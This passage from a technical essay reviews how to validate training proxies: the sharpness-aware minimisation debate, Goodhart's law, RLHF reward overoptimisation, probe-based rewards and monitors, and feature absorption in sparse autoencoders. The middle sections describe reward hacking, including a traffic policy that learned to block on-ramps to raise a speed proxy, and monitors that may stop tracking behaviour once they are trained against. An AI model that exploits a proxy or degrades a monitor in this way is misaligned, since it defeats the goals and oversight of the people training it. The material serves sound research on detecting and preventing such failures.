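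where $u$ and $v$ are random variation between runs. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a total effect of $c + ab$. The part $ab$ passes through the property, and $c$ covers everything else, such as smaller weights.

Suppose the property has no effect on the benefit, so $b = 0$, and that $a = c = 1$. Let $\lambda$ take the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, which gives it a variance of 2, and let $u$ and $v$ be independent with variance 0.5. The correlation between property and benefit is then $2/2.5 = 0.8$, even though the property does not influence the benefit.

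Comparing runs with the same $\lambda$ removes this common cause. The researcher subtracts the average for that $\lambda$ from each reading and correlates the remainders. In this example, that correlation is zero on average. With five values of $\lambda$, detecting a correlation of 0.5 between the remainders takes about 33 runs. If half of the measured variation in the property is noise, the correlation shrinks to 0.35 and the number of runs needed rises to about 65.

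A correlation between runs with the same $\lambda$ could still have another cause, because a good initialization might improve the measurements of both the property and the benefit. Changing the property by several methods is a stronger test. If the benefit comes only from the property, models with equal amounts of the property should benefit equally, no matter which method produced it.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

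Researchers have run many tests of this kind on the idea that flat minima generalise better. Training brings a network's weights to a minimum, where the training loss is low. The minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. The usual intuition is that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, so it should stay low at the trained weights if the minimum is flat.

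Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned this idea into a training method called SAM. They define sharpness as the largest rise in the training loss $L$ within a distance $\rho$ of the weights $w$:

$$S_\rho(w) = \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon) - L(w).$$

SAM minimises $L(w) + S_\rho(w)$, along with an ordinary penalty on large weights. Sharpness is therefore an auxiliary loss with a fixed weight of one, and $\rho$ sets its strength. Each update has three steps:

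1. Compute the gradient $g = \nabla L(w)$ on a batch.
2. Move uphill by a distance $\rho$, to $w + \rho\, g/\|g\|$.
3. Compute the gradient there, and use it to update the original weights $w$.

At a minimum of the loss, sharpness is about $\rho^2 h/2$, where $h$ is the loss's curvature in its most curved direction (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). Foret and colleagues measured $h$ in an image classifier and found about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM. With $\rho = 0.05$, these values give sharpnesses of about 0.03 and 0.00125. SAM's three steps don't compute $h$, so measuring it was a real check that SAM had produced the intended property.

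SAM also reduced one network's error on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 18.8% to 16.5%, averaged over five runs. Ordinary training was allowed up to twice as many passes through the data, so SAM's extra gradient computation doesn't explain the gain.

Foret and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, the loss on new data is at most the worst training loss within distance $\rho$ of the model's weights, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights. This is an upper bound, so it doesn't imply that the flatter of two models will do better. They found that sharpness measured on small groups of examples predicted generalisation better than the theorem's version, which is measured on the whole training set.

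### Sharper weights for the same function

Sharpness depends on a network's weights as well as on the function they compute. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network with rectifier units, which set negative values to zero, can be made arbitrarily sharper by changing its weights without changing its function.

The network $f(x) = \theta_2 \max(0, \theta_1 x)$ has two weights and is trained on one example, $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, with the loss $\tfrac12 (f(x) - y)^2$. Multiplying $\theta_1$ by any positive $\alpha$ and dividing $\theta_2$ by $\alpha$ leaves every output unchanged. When the network fits the example exactly, the largest curvature of the loss is $\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2$, which is 2 for the weights $(1, 1)$ and 100.01 for the weights $(10, 0.1)$.

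Unlike the rescaling that shrinks an SAE's penalty, this rescaling can't reduce the sharpness to zero, because $\alpha^2 + 1/\alpha^2$ is never below 2. It shows that a sharp model can generalise as well as a flat one, but not that a model can appear flat without being flat.

Adaptive sharpness removes the problem by allowing larger changes to larger weights. In the example, it multiplies each second derivative by the sizes of the two weights involved, which gives a curvature of 2 for both versions. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that even adaptive sharpness can decrease without any change in which classes the model chooses. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs lowers both the cross-entropy loss and the sharpness. They therefore also measured sharpness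 after dividing the outputs by their spread.

### Flatter models that are no more accurate

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, trained an image classifier with SAM at different values of $\rho$, using four seeds for each value and stopping each run at 99% training accuracy. With batches of 100 images, a larger $\rho$ lowered the curvature and raised test accuracy. With batches of 5,000, a larger $\rho$ still lowered the curvature, but test accuracy didn't rise and sometimes fell slightly.

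They then changed the curvature by other methods:

- A higher learning rate lowered curvature at every batch size, but improved accuracy only with smaller batches.
- Raising the learning rate and the batch size together lowered curvature and left accuracy about the same.
- Very strong dropout lowered curvature and reduced accuracy.
- Batch normalisation, which standardises activations within each batch, improved accuracy with large batches and high learning rates but did not lower curvature.

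Some small-batch and large-batch models had similar curvature, but the small-batch models were much more accurate. These methods therefore can't improve accuracy through curvature alone, though curvature could still contribute when batches are small. Kaur and colleagues measured ordinary curvature, which rescaling can change, so their results are weaker evidence against adaptive sharpness.

*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) studies a problem simple enough to solve by calculation. Each input has 30 values, all +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The network has one layer of hidden units, and sharpness is the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

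One solution uses four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two input values, and is right on every possible input. Another memorises the training set, with each hidden unit active on exactly one training example, and outputs zero for every other input. Both have a sharpness of $4\sqrt{31} \approx 22.3$, the lowest possible for a network of this kind that fits the data, so sharpness can't distinguish them. In the experiment, SAM reached a flatter minimum than ordinary gradient descent with a penalty on large weights, but did much worse on new data.

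Small changes to the network altered the result. Without the constant offsets in the hidden units, every flattest solution generalises if there is enough training data, and SAM generalised perfectly. With a simplified normalisation layer, a memorising solution is again among the flattest, but SAM found a solution that generalises, so something other than flatness must have favoured it. Results from such small networks disprove the general rule but don't show how often it fails in practice. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves a similar result for convex problems, where a sharpness-aware method can reach a flat minimum that generalises worse than the one ordinary gradient descent finds.

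### More accuracy from less flattening

*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) linked the poorer generalisation of large-batch training to sharp minima. The remedies it tested narrowed the generalisation gap but left the minima relatively sharp, which was an early sign that flatness wasn't necessary for better generalisation.

Müller, Rolnick and colleagues (2023), in *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs*, found the same pattern in SAM itself. They limited the uphill move in step 2 to the trainable parameters of the normalisation layers, which are typically about 0.1% of all parameters. On CIFAR-100, one network's accuracy was 80.7% with ordinary training, 83.1% with full SAM and 84.2% with the limited version, averaged over three seeds. Yet the limited version reduced sharpness less than full SAM. Moving equally few parameters elsewhere did not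 work as well, so the gain depended on which parameters moved. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the results were mixed, and the most accurate version moved all the parameters.

### The learning rate as a common cause

Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with different settings. Among networks trained with the same image augmentations, those with lower adaptive sharpness tended to be more accurate. Across all the networks, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 in one comparison and −0.36 in another.

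The learning rate explains much of this. Higher learning rates generally led to flatter minima. They can also improve generalisation when a network trains from scratch, so flatness and accuracy rise together. But fine-tuning a model at a high learning rate can destroy good features it has already learned. In a set of 72 image classifiers, most fine-tuned with different settings, the flatter models did worse on unusual images such as sketches.

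Andriushchenko and colleagues also compared 50 fine-tuned language models that differed only in their seed, so differences in settings can't have affected the result. The rank correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was never above 0.04. If there were no real correlation, 95% of samples of 50 models would give values between about -0.19 and 0.19, so the study could have missed a weak link but probably not a strong one. However, the models did almost equally well on ordinary test examples, which left little variation in error to predict. Error varied substantially only on the tests with a different kind of example, where some models had twice the error of others.

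### How defenders of flatness reply

*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) objects that the counterexamples are pathological and that sharpness and test error are strongly correlated in practice. It cites a comparison of more than 40 proposed predictors of generalisation, in which measures of sharpness were among the best. The first objection is fair against Dinh and colleagues, who constructed their sharp networks by hand, but Kaur and colleagues obtained theirs by ordinary training. A common cause, such as the learning rate, would also produce a correlation across many training settings.

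Others reply that the critics have measured the wrong kind of sharpness. Researchers have proposed several measures that rescaling can't change, including one based on information geometry that *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) cites. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested 12 definitions on CIFAR-10 and found none that worked consistently. They also show why one definition may never suit every problem. In a simple linear model, one form of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and another equals the largest of them. The coefficients $(2, 0, 0)$ have a sum of 2 and a maximum of 2, while $(1, 1, 1)$ have a sum of 3 and a maximum of 1, so the first model is flatter by the sum and the second is flatter by the maximum. The sum is the better guide if most of the true coefficients are zero, and the maximum is better if they are all of similar size. A researcher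 who chooses a definition because it predicted accuracy in one set of models needs to test it on new ones.

A weaker claim is that flatness is necessary for good generalisation but not sufficient. The memorising network of Wen and colleagues is consistent with this claim, because it is flat. Sharp models that generalise well would be evidence against it, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that both sharp and flat models can generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks.

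*On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) is part of continuing theoretical work on why SAM tends to find flat minima. A proof that SAM produces flatness would support the link between the loss and flatness, but not the link between flatness and accuracy.

SAM is still useful as a training method, whatever explains its gains in accuracy. The evidence rules out flatness as a complete explanation, though it may be part of one for networks trained with small batches. A more direct test would train networks with both full SAM and the version limited to normalisation layers, at several values of $\rho$ and with enough seeds to estimate each average. If flatness accounts for the gain, models from the two versions with equal adaptive sharpness should be equally accurate.

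## What stronger optimisation does to a good proxy

A measure can agree closely with the target property across dozens of models and still fail once a researcher trains on it. None of those models was trained on the measure, so a model usually scored well because it had the property. Training on the measure favours any model with a high score, including models that score higher than their amount of the property justifies. Stronger optimisation finds more of these models. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

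Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the measure a proxy and the thing it stands for the goal. They describe four ways in which optimisation can break the link between the two:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high score also means choosing lucky noise.
- Extremal: very high scores occur under conditions where the usual relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits, for example, so its highest readings are a poor guide to the damage.
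- Causal: someone changes the proxy, or something that connects it to the goal, and the relationship disappears. A teacher who alters the students' grades raises the grades but not what the students know. Halving an SAE's activations and doubling its dictionary vectors similarly lowers the L1 penalty but not the number of active latents.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals responds to the choice of proxy. In a well-known story about colonial India, the British paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward.

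These effects often occur together.

### Choosing the best of 10,000 models

Suppose that the true quality $G$ of a group of models is normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. A measure $M$ adds independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the expected quality of a model with score $m$, which here becomes

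$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = 50 + (m - 50)\,\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 5^2} = 50 + 0.8\,(m - 50).$$

A model that scores 70 has an expected quality of 66. On average, four fifths of any lead over the mean is real and one fifth is luck. The score therefore overstates quality by more as it rises, but the model with the highest score is still the best choice. If all errors were like this, stronger optimisation would never make the model worse.

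Now suppose that one model in 1,000 also has a fault that adds 100 to its score without affecting its quality. The correlation between score and quality hardly changes, falling from 0.89 to 0.86. A validation study of 35 models would contain no faulty model 97% of the time. The table gives averages for the model with the highest score:

| Number of models | Score, no fault | True quality, no fault | True quality, with the fault |
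|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 | 64 | 64 |
| 100 | 78 | 72 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 79 | 62 |
| 10,000 | 93 | 84 | 63 |

Among 10,000 models, about ten have the fault, and one of those ten almost always has the highest score, so choosing from 10,000 models gives a worse result than choosing from 100. This is an extremal effect, because nearly all scores above 100 come from faulty models. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows a similar effect for continuous errors. Normally distributed errors do little harm, but if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

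Training can be a much stronger search than this. Gradient descent doesn't draw models at random, so it can reach faulty models far rarer than one in 1,000.

### Correlation under a base policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a good proxy in a way that allows for such failures. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The definition starts from a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving. A proxy reward is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The definition does not constrain the proxy on states and actions that the base policy never reaches.

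In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, the true reward is higher when total commuting time is lower, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when cars behave like human drivers. A policy trained on average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

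Their main theorem limits how much harm this can do. Let $P$ and $T$ be the proxy and true rewards, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy then splits into two parts,

$$P = rT + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,W,$$

where $W$ also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is uncorrelated with $T$ under the base policy. Averaging over the trained policy $\pi$ and rearranging gives

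$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[T] = \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[W]\right).$$

Training raises $P$, and it can do so by raising $W$ instead of $T$. But $W$ can only rise if the policy visits different states or takes different actions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}} - 1\right]$$

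and $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ are how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[T] \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

For example, let $r = 0.8$, and suppose training has raised the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations, with $\chi^2 = 4$. The true reward must have risen by at least $(1.5 - 0.6 \times 2)/0.8 = 0.375$ standard deviations. If further training raises the proxy gain to 2 and $\chi^2$ to 16, the lower bound falls to $(2 - 0.6 \times 4)/0.8 = -0.5$. The policy may now be worse than the initial policy, although its proxy reward is higher.

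Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend maximising the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. The weight $\lambda$ is $0.6\sigma$ for a correlation of $r = 0.8$ and $0.31\sigma$ for $r = 0.95$, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. To estimate $r$, a researcher needs true rewards for at least a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

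The usual penalty in language model training is the KL divergence, which grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ when a policy spends more time in rare situations. Suppose the trained policy spends half its time in a situation that takes up 1% of the base policy's time. The KL divergence is 1.6 and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ is 4.9. If the situation takes up only 0.01% of the base policy's time, the KL divergence rises to 3.9, but $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ to 50.

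The usual penalty also compares only the actions the two policies choose in each state. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by this standard, yet the patient's glucose levels went far outside the healthy range. Comparing the states the policies reach, as well as their actions, would detect this.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties with five seeds each:

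| Training | True reward, insulin (thousands) | True reward, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | 16.94 |

In the language model task, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing states and actions. The $\chi^2$ penalty was clearly better for insulin, but its lead of 0.13 for the language model is smaller than the KL penalty's standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds. The table also shows each penalty at the weight that gave the best true reward, and a researcher who can't measure the true reward couldn't identify that weight.

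An auxiliary loss has no base policy, but the models used to validate a measure play a similar role. A high correlation across those models is weak evidence about a model that has become very different from them through training on the measure.

### The point where true reward peaks

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as optimisation continues. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a language model then trains on the predicted reward. Testing the result at every stage would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined its scores as the true, or gold, reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. These proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion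 parameters.

They optimised each proxy in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. For both, they measured the distance from the starting model as $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, where the KL divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Two simple curves fitted the gold reward well, and setting their derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

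| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward at distance $d$ | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ |
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold reward under best-of-$n$ peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. At $d = 4$ the entire gain is gone. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they could be optimised further before the gold reward fell.

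Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed that it predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The exact shapes are less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits results from methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, but a quadratic in $d$ fits about as well.

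In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given distance. It only made training settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping early, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings. If the result also holds for Laidlaw and colleagues' language model, stopping the unpenalised run earlier might have prevented much of its loss of true reward.

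The experiment uses the gold reward model in place of people, so it can't detect failures that come from a difference between the answers people choose and what they actually want.

### How far to optimise

KL distance alone isn't enough to decide when to stop optimising. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-$n$ did for the same gain in reward, so even Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods. KL isn't reliable across models either. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), language models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from their starting points without immediately collapsing, while a 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely over-optimised at similar divergences.

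The amount of data behind the proxy matters too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true reward when a proxy comes from $M$ comparisons and the KL divergence is at most $K$:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to pick out better answers. If $p = 0.01$, increasing the data tenfold, from $M = 30{,}000$ to $M = 300{,}000$, raises the useful divergence only from 6.4 to 8.7 and the limit only from $3.6\sigma$ to $4.2\sigma$.

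Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell them apart. The results do rule out growth in proportion to $M$, which explained only 57%. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, so they don't show that the same rule holds for reinforcement learning.

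Collecting new comparisons during training and refitting the reward model should help more. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold reward. Three rounds would add $1.10\,\beta d$, and nine rounds would add twice as much. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

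### Using a probe's output as the reward

A probe can also supply the reward. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this method to reduce hallucinations, or false claims, in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter language model. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked claims with web search, and the researchers trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations. Two monitoring probes found claims in the text and flagged those that were probably false. Gemma then kept, retracted or corrected each flagged claim, and two reward probes estimated whether a retraction or correction had succeeded. Reinforcement learning raised this estimate, along with scores for clarity and relevance. The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, not those of the model in training.

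The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Much of this came from monitoring and correcting text as the model wrote it, which reduced hallucinations by roughly 31% even with the original model. Without monitoring, the trained model made 10% fewer false claims.

Prasad and colleagues checked the probes in several ways:

- On held-out examples, they measured the AUC, which is the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. It was 0.94 for the probe that flags false claims. They also checked calibration, for instance whether predictions of 70% were right about 70% of the time.
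- On text from the trained model, 85% of the claims that the monitoring probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56% of all false claims. When the corrections stayed out of the text, these figures were 88% and 61%. The researchers did not tune the threshold for this test.
- They used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 corrections, reading activations first from the original model and then from the trained one. Gemini judged the chosen corrections about equally successful in both cases.
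- At intervals during training, Gemini also judged the model's corrections. The success rate rose for most of the 360 steps, so the outside judgement improved along with the reward.

The last check is the strongest evidence against over-optimisation, because the reward probes alone could not have shown its result. The second check is less relevant than it looks, because training did not use the monitoring probes as a reward. The third covers only one seed and compares two sources of activations after training, so accuracy could have fallen for both. Comparing the reward probes' AUC on corrections written before and after training would test this directly.

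Gemini was also not fully independent, because it supplied the labels for the probes and the evaluation reused the same prompts and tools. If Gemini wrongly accepted a certain kind of claim, the probes could have learned to accept it too, and the error would not have shown up in the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by checking many of the labels by hand.

The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not reduced its errors by saying less. Its scores on standard benchmarks were similar to those before training. The largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2, on a test of general knowledge.

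A monitor used as a training signal may stop reflecting the behaviour it monitors, and Prasad and colleagues say their result might not hold under further optimisation.

### Refitting probes as the model changes

A probe often remains usable after ordinary further training. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four language models to recognise unsafe requests, then applied them unchanged to later versions of the same models, whose further training had not used the probes. The direction in activation space that separated safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the change in AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on the original set of prompts and from −0.015 to +0.053 on an independent set.

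*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes for harmful content as a training signal and either updated them continuously or refitted them from scratch after each update to the model. In both cases the probes' directions rotated by up to about 90 degrees, but a linear probe could still detect the harmful content from the activations. A researcher should therefore measure a probe's accuracy on current, labelled outputs rather than infer it from how far the probe's direction has rotated.

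*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that retrained probes consistently regained high accuracy. Keeping a group of older probes out of training added little when retraining was possible. The study tested only one property, on a 1-billion-parameter model. A retrained probe's accuracy shows only that the activations still contain the information, so checking whether the model's behaviour has improved requires examining its outputs.

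### Withholding one measure during training

To notice when a proxy stops working, a researcher needs at least one measure that training can't influence directly:

1. Before training, choose an independent measure whose errors are likely to differ from those of the first, and keep it out of training and model selection.
2. Calculate both measures at regular checkpoints.
3. If the first measure is a probe, label some of the current model's outputs at intervals and fit a new probe to them. Compare the old and new probes on labelled examples that neither has seen.
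4. Stop when the first measure keeps improving but the withheld one levels off or gets worse.

A widening gap between score and quality isn't enough reason to stop. In the example with only normal noise, the gap grew from 3 to 9 points as the number of models rose from 10 to 10,000, but quality also rose by 20 points. The withheld measure is also noisy. If that noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, even a drop of 5 points between two checkpoints could be chance.

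The withheld measure doesn't have to score every output, so it can be expensive. Prasad and colleagues estimated that using Gemini as the reward for 300 steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with $3,800 for the probes. At the same rate per correction, using Gemini to judge a random 1% of the corrections would have cost about $3,400.

Stopping at the checkpoint that scores best on the withheld measure uses that measure to choose a model, so the final result needs new data or a third measure. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average.

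## A full example: sparsity in sparse autoencoders

Researchers have tried nearly all of these checks on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The auxiliary loss is the L1 penalty, added to the reconstruction error with weight $\lambda$, and the target property is that each latent stands for one meaningful feature. Defined without reference to the loss, this property holds when the latent is active exactly when the feature is present and its dictionary vector points in the feature's direction. One claimed benefit is that a researcher can then steer the language model by changing a latent. In the calculations below, all dictionary vectors have length one, so the SAE can't reduce the penalty by halving the activations and doubling the vectors.

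### Activations that come out too small

Suppose that an input needs only one latent, with a correct activation of $x$. If the latent's activation is $a$ instead, the loss is

$$(x - a)^2 + \lambda a.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $a = x - \lambda/2$. For $x = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, an activation of 0.9 minimizes the loss. The loss there is $0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19$, compared with 0.20 at the correct activation of 1.

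Researchers call this effect shrinkage. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every activation, so it distorts weak ones most. An activation of 0.3 becomes 0.2, and anything below 0.1 becomes zero.

Shrinkage makes reconstructions worse but barely affects the target property, because all but the weakest activations stay nonzero and the dictionary vectors still point the same way. It also makes L1 a poor measure of sparsity. In the example, L1 drops by 10% while the number of active latents stays the same. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed gated SAEs to avoid shrinkage. A gated SAE determines which latents are active separately from how strongly they activate, and the penalty applies only to the first step.

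### A parent feature absorbed by its child

A more serious fault appears when one feature implies another. Suppose the parent feature, "starts with S", is present on 10% of inputs, and the child feature, "the word *short*", is present on 2%, always together with the parent. Their directions $p$ and $c$ are orthogonal unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when present.

The intended SAE has one latent with the vector $p$ and another with the vector $c$. The child's latent could instead have the vector $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, which contains both features, and the parent's latent could be zero whenever the child is present. To compute the parent's latent this way, the encoder only has to subtract the input's component along $c$ from its component along $p$, which gives 1 when only the parent is present and 0 when both are.

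| | Share of inputs | Separate latents: parent's, child's | Absorbed: parent's, child's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 8% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Parent and child | 2% | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Neither | 90% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Mean L0 | | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Mean L1 | | 0.12 | 0.108 |
| Reconstruction error | | 0 | 0 |

Both SAEs reconstruct every input perfectly, and the second is sparser by both measures. If each shrinks its activations to the values that minimize the total loss at $\lambda = 0.2$, that loss is 0.0228 for the separate latents and 0.0207 for the absorbed ones. But in the second SAE, the parent's latent does not activate on 20% of the inputs that contain its feature.

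Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this fault feature absorption and proved that the sparsity loss falls steadily as the child's latent takes over more of the parent. Their proof leaves the lengths of the vectors free, which gives a final L1 of 0.10 instead of 0.108. The loss also falls steadily with vectors of length one. If the child's vector is proportional to $c + \delta p$, the activations on an input with both features add up to

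$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which decreases from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Gradient descent therefore has no barrier to cross on the way to full absorption.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training SAEs on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, its parent, the SAE absorbed the parent but still recovered the two unrelated features.

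They also found partial absorption. When the parent's strength varied between inputs, its latent was still active alongside the child's, but at about 0.22 instead of 1. When the child sometimes occurred without the parent, the parent's latent was active at 0.67. A test that detects only inactive latents would miss both cases.

When a parent has only one child, it is reasonable to say that the absorbed latents each have one meaning, namely "starts with S but isn't *short*" and "*short*, including its first letter". But a real parent may have hundreds of children, some absorbed and some not, and a person who looks at the inputs that most strongly activate the parent's latent will see only words that start with S. If the parent were "deceptive text", a researcher using its latent as a detector would not know which kinds of deception it missed.

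### Absorption in a language model

Chanin and colleagues found the same fault in SAEs that Google DeepMind had published for the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word *short*. A different latent, which responds to variants of *short*, activated instead.

To find out whether this latent carried the missing information, they asked the model for the first letter of *short* and set latents to zero. Zeroing the *short* latent reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other. They then deleted only the part of the latent's dictionary vector that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, which a probe had found. After that, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect, so that part of the vector must have supplied the first letter.

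The *short* latent's dictionary vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But the *short* latent was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount in that direction. Someone who compared only the dictionary vectors could easily have overlooked this contribution.

To measure how common absorption is, they looked for words where a probe identified the first letter but all the SAE's main latents for that letter were inactive. They counted a case as absorption only if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. Absorption occurred in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents.

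They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they think the measure probably underestimates absorption because it ignores partial cases. It also covers only first-letter spelling, which is an unusually clean hierarchy, so the absorption rate could be quite different for features such as topics or intentions.

### What TopK and JumpReLU fix

Newer designs replace the L1 penalty with direct control of L0:

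- TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK does this for a whole batch. With four inputs and $k = 2$, it keeps the eight largest activations overall, so one input may have four active latents and another only one.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold and sets activations below it to zero. A penalty on the number of active latents determines how high the thresholds go. Because this number has no useful gradient, training relies on an approximation.

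Activations of 0.9 and 1 each count as one active latent, so the count gives no incentive to shrink an activation from 1 to 0.9. Making the dictionary vectors longer doesn't change the count either. In these designs, the computed term therefore largely matches the intended quantity.

L0 still needs checking on held-out text. After training, researchers usually convert a BatchTopK SAE to use one fixed threshold, so that its output for one input doesn't depend on the other inputs in the batch. The average number of latents above that threshold on new text may differ from $k$.

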